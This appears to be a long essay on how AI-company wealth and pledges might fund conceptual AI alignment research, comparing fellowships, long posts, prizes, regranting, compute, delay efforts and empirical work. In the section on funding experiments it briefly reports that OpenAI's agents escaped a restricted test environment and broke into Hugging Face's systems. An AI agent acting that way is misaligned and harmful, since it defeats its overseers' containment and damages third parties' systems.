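- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI. At a valuation of $850 billion, that is worth about $220 billion.
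- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they own 13 per cent of a company worth $900 billion, the pledges come to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's other staff may have about $60 billion in charitable accounts. Ransohoff scaled this up from an older estimate.

These add up to $370 billion, and spending a tenth each year gives $37 billion. The higher figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors spend 15 per cent a year, which would come to $111 billion. Ransohoff rounds this down to $100 billion.

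The estimate covers every cause these donors might support, including global health, education and animal welfare. Ransohoff compares it with the $600 billion Americans already give to charity each year. Nobody has a good estimate of how much will go to AI safety, let alone to conceptual alignment.

The spending rate is doubtful too. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that wealthy people in earlier booms gave away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield about $4 billion to $6 billion. In the same discussion, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says he doesn't think about 10 per cent is a crazy assumption, because these donors may spend faster than earlier ones did. But the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated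 OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. $1 billion is a lot for a new foundation, but it's less than half of 1 per cent of $220 billion.

The value of the pledges also changes quickly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion when investors thought Anthropic was worth $380 billion. By May, Ransohoff's figure was more than twice as high. A fall in AI share prices would reduce their value, and nobody can force the founders to keep their promises. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, the grants its foundation had promised to charities disappeared. A funder who offers a five-year post should therefore set aside all five years' pay at the start.

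Still, conceptual alignment is so small that it would need only a tiny share. One thousandth of $37 billion is $37 million a year, enough to employ more than 120 people at $300,000 each. Finding the people and deciding which of them to support would be harder. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and Resolution says the field lacks experienced researchers to found new organisations.

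### Mathematicians looking for something else to do

Many young mathematicians may soon be available. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey about AI that three MIT graduate students ran in September and early October 2026. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions; about 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of those who answered the relevant question, 69.9 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

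Nearly all respondents replied before OpenAI released hundreds of new results on 6 October, so the figure might be higher now. But the survey spread through departmental mailing lists and group chats, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey wasn't a rigorous scientific study.

Mathematicians who are less likely to stay in the field also may not want to work on alignment. One person was considering a move into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about the danger and believed they could make a difference. Others were considering applied work or planned to stay in mathematics until they were forced out. A funder could reach more of them by offering a visit or a paid term than by asking them to change careers immediately.

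The survey doesn't measure whether these mathematicians would be good at finding definitions, and AI has made this harder to judge from their publications. One respondent had written papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had found, and said they were good for a CV but not a source of pride. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) recommend that mathematics departments stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability, and rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams. Alignment funders could similarly give an applicant a vague question and spend a day discussing it with them.

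### Short fellowships and long posts

A short fellowship helps with selection, because a few months of watching somebody think reveals much more than an application does. It's also cheap. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* pays $20,000 to $30,000 for ten weeks' work on AI and mathematics, so $1 million would pay for at least 33 similar fellowships in alignment. However, each fellow also needs a mentor and may choose a minor problem because it fits into ten weeks. Many will leave with an unfinished idea and no funding to finish it.

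Funders can offer long, unconditional posts, in which researchers keep their salary whether or not they publish. This lets them spend two years on a question that may have no answer. Few existing schemes go this far. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, run jointly with Principles of Intelligence. The Simons Foundation's *Simons Fellows in Mathematics* programme funds professors to extend a research leave from one term to a full academic year. A similar scheme for alignment would let established mathematicians try the field without resigning.

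A researcher in a long-term position could spend five years on a hopeless idea, using money that could have supported someone else. A funder could reduce this risk by requiring the researcher to discuss the work regularly with critics, while leaving the researcher free to ignore their advice.

Other funders may have to create posts in which young researchers can pursue their own ideas. Resolution would like the field to offer such posts, but it doesn't currently plan to hire anyone who still needs a lot of mentoring. It accepts that this could reduce young researchers' opportunities, especially if it also recruits the experienced people who would have mentored them elsewhere.

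### How to spend $30 million

The choice between many short grants and a few long ones depends on how soon anyone can tell whether a research direction is promising. In an invented example, a funder with $30 million can pay for either 100 two-year fellowships at $150,000 a year or 20 five-year posts at $300,000 a year. Each person starts one research direction, and 5 per cent of the directions are promising.

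If six months is long enough to tell whether a direction is promising, the fellowships are much better. They produce five promising directions on average, and each fellow still has 18 months of funding left. The 20 long posts produce only one on average, with a 36 per cent chance of producing none.

If it takes three years to tell whether a research direction is promising, five of the hundred fellows will, on average, have a promising one when their funding ends, but neither they nor the funder will know which five. The long posts will still produce, on average, one direction that is known to be promising, with two years of funding left to develop it.

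The funder could do better than either option. If six months is enough, it could spend $15 million on 200 six-month trials at the lower salary and expect to find ten promising directions. The other $15 million would give the ten researchers who found them five-year posts at $300,000 a year. If three years are needed, the funder could pay for 60 three-year posts at $150,000 a year, find three promising directions on average, and have $3 million left to continue them.

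| How the funder spends $30 million | Promising directions found if their worth shows after 6 months | If it shows after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 six-month trials, with $15 million kept for the best | 10 | 0 |
| 100 two-year fellowships | 5 | 0 |
| 60 three-year posts, with $3 million kept for the best | 3 | 3 |
| 20 five-year posts at double the salary | 1 | 1 |

A funder who thought a direction equally likely to take six months or three years would expect five promising directions from the 200 trials and three from the three-year posts. But the trials have an even chance of producing none. A funder who wants to avoid that risk could reasonably choose the three-year posts, although these would be too short if a direction took even a month longer.

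The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to succeed. The higher salary and greater security of the five-year posts might attract better people, but those people would need a 15 per cent chance of success, rather than 5 per cent, to match the three-year posts. The example also assumes that somebody has time to judge the results. An experienced reader who spent 20 hours on each of the 200 trials would need 4,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

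If superintelligence is only a few years away, funders would probably do more good by supporting research directions that are already several years old. If it arrives in four years and a new direction needs three to show its worth, only one year will be left to use it.

### Help for people who already have a direction

If good leaders are rare, the cheapest way for funders to get more research may be to free up those leaders' time. Suppose a leader spends 40 per cent of the week on fundraising, hiring and administration. Hiring a manager to do three-quarters of this work would raise the leader's research time from 60 to 90 per cent of the week, an increase of half. A second manager would save much less time. Hiring an engineer or a close collaborator might help even more than the first manager, but none of this helps if the leader's idea is wrong.

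Resolution will be a large test of this approach. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, will oversee a handful of research directors who choose their own questions and staff but share engineers, security and computing. Irving and the other founders hope that a partial success in one area will fill a gap in another, and that people who work together will notice this sooner than people in separate organisations who compare notes every six months. People who talk constantly may also come to make the same mistakes, though giving each director control over hiring should reduce that risk a little.

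Small early grants can also help a leader get started. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a scheme that gives individuals a budget to spend on projects they know about. In 2023 four of them together gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, one of the two groups that later formed Resolution. Manifund calculates that if this money had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, or 53 times as much. Manifund's whole regranting budget up to then was $5.2 million.

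That calculation, which Manifund published while it was raising money, measures what a later funder was willing to pay rather than progress on alignment. It does show that an early grant can keep a group going until a larger funder notices it. Regranting also avoids relying on the same few professional grantmakers, who may all turn down the same strange idea. Thirteen people gave away $2 million through the scheme in 2025, and it could grow without many more staff.

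### Prizes

Prizes are attractive to a funder who can't tell in advance who will succeed. The Ansari X Prize, the best-known modern example, offered $10 million for the first private spacecraft to carry the weight of three people into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered and together spent more than $100 million, while the organisers paid only the winner.

The judges could easily see whether a spacecraft had flown, but there is no similar test for a definition of a goal. The ELK contest took up weeks of its judges' time without producing a solution. Entrants also go unpaid unless they win, which excludes most graduate students who have to pay rent. Prizes are therefore most useful once someone has formulated a problem whose solutions a computer can check.

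A funder could try paying for conceptual work after the fact. For example, it could announce an annual $1 million prize for the most useful alignment concept from five years earlier. By then, judges could see whether other researchers had used the idea and whether anyone had found a fatal flaw. The prize wouldn't support researchers during those five years, so it would work best alongside long-term research positions. It could also reward fashionable ideas instead of good ones.

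### Paying people to formulate problems and read

AI systems can now prove theorems easily, which makes it more important to choose which ones to prove. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao expects mathematicians to keep a role in deciding which results matter and how to present them. Hardly anyone in alignment has this kind of work as their job. Experienced people do it between their own projects, and they get little credit for a careful report on somebody else's draft.

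A funder could hire ten such people for about $3 million a year. Some would turn vague worries into precise questions, and others would publish reviews that explain what is wrong with a proposal and whether the author should continue. Hiring them would relieve the shortage of readers. Tsimerman's institute might formulate some of these questions. Hemmadi (2026) reports that it plans to develop precise methods for quantifying the risks of AI.

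The best readers of proposals are often the best researchers, so hiring them to read full-time could slow their own work. A funder could instead pay many people to read for half a day a week. It should also send each proposal to at least two readers who disagree about how alignment is likely to be solved, because a single group of official reviewers could enforce one view of the subject.

### Computing for theory

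Computing power is the easiest of these things to buy. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 62 per cent of those who used an AI subscription paid for at least some of it themselves. One respondent worried that competition for jobs would come to depend on who could afford the most powerful models. A grant of a few thousand dollars could make a large difference to a researcher in this position.

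Reed, who interviewed Irving for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate. AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, check proofs and run numerical experiments to see whether a conjecture is plausible. Resolution expects each kind of check to catch some mistakes that another misses, which would let people supervise many more lines of work at once.

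It also expects to need good security, because AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with organisations that can't protect them. Small groups and independent researchers can't easily afford this, so a funder could pay for a secure system that many of them share.

But more computing won't determine which definition to use. Resolution's founders say choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

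### Buying time

People who think alignment depends on rare insights or decades of work often want to fund efforts to delay the point when a solution is needed, rather than fund the research itself. This makes sense if nobody can make the research much faster.

In the model in which a research direction takes at least ten years, ten directions give a 39 per cent chance that at least one will finish before a deadline 11 years away. Doubling the number of directions raises this to 63 per cent, but delaying the deadline by two years raises it to 78 per cent. If the deadline is nine years away, a two-year delay raises the chance from zero to 39 per cent.

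Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Funders may struggle to bring about any of these. Companies and governments have strong reasons to keep developing AI, a rule in one country may only move the work to another, and any delay postpones the benefits of AI. In the United States, private foundations can't pay for political campaigns and face tight limits on funding lobbying, though individual donors have much more freedom.

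Money for this kind of work may also stay scarce. According to Transformer, groups that want to stop or pause the development of more powerful AI, such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are unlikely to receive much from Anthropic shareholders. A donor who doesn't depend on AI companies could therefore make more difference by funding this work than by adding to a large research grant.

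Theoretical research and efforts to slow AI development can support each other. Reed reports that Irving would consider it useful to prove that an approach to alignment faces a fundamental obstacle, because such a proof could justify slowing down. A government is more likely to act on a specific result that independent experts can check than on a general warning.

Some people would use the extra time to make humans more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for this because he thinks people today may not be capable of solving alignment. The most direct method would be to select embryos, or eventually edit them, for genes associated with intelligence. But a child born in 2028 won't turn 20 until 2048 and would then need years of training, and nobody has a way to make an adult much more intelligent. This approach therefore makes sense only with a very long delay, and it raises serious ethical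 questions. Tallinn also wants to fund AI tools that help people think, which could be useful much sooner.

### The case for funding experiments instead

Even if conceptual alignment would benefit from more people, a funder could get better results by spending on empirical work, which can affect the systems that companies are building now. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an empirical safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating with two researchers from another organisation, according to TNW. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

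Theory has no comparable record. Resolution says that no existing theory nonprofit has affected how companies train their most powerful models. If those companies are two or three years from superintelligence, a promising definition that needs ten years of development will arrive too late. Empirical groups can also take on newcomers more easily than theory groups can.

The main reply is that conceptual work receives much less funding than experimental work, so each extra dollar should achieve more. Suppose the field spends $30 million a year on conceptual work and $300 million on experimental work, and that within each area every doubling of spending is equally useful, whatever the starting budget. An extra $30 million would double the conceptual budget but raise the experimental budget by only a tenth, which is about one-seventh of a doubling. Conceptual work is then the better choice unless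 doubling experimental spending is more than about seven times as useful as doubling conceptual spending.

The grant to Resolution weakens this argument. If spending on theory has already risen to $100 million, another $30 million is less than two-fifths of a doubling. Theory is then the better choice only if doubling spending on it is worth more than about 36 per cent as much as doubling spending on experimental work. People who expect superintelligence within three years and think trial and error can align it would put the value of theory below that threshold, while people who think companies will have only one chance would put it far above.

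### Measurements to start now

Funders could learn a lot about these questions from grants they are going to make anyway. The $30 million example depends on how long it takes to tell whether a research direction is worthwhile, and nobody has measured this. A funder could ask several experts to score the same fifty directions after six months, one year, two years and three years. If the six-month scores predict the later ones well, short trials are enough. If they predict almost nothing, the funder should pay for longer positions. The experts shouldn't see their own earlier scores, because they may stick to them.

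If funders tracked their applicants for five years, they would see where the field loses people. They should include the applicants they rejected, just as MATS could follow up with the people on its waiting list. Each year, funders could ask everyone what problem they are working on, who pays them and whether anyone else has used their ideas.

Choosing at random among applicants with nearly equal scores would make the comparison fairer, but it would require many applicants. Suppose 20 per cent of people with a grant are still doing conceptual research after five years, compared with 10 per cent of those without one. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A funder with 40 near-ties a year would take ten years to find 400 people, so several funders would have to pool their applicants.

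Funders could start taking measurements that would be useful within months. They could record how many hours experienced people spend reading each proposal, and how often two readers agree about it without consulting each other. They could also count how many applicants independently propose the same idea. If that number grows quickly as more people apply, the field is getting crowded, and the next grant should probably go to someone with an unusual background. If it hardly grows, there is probably room for many more people.
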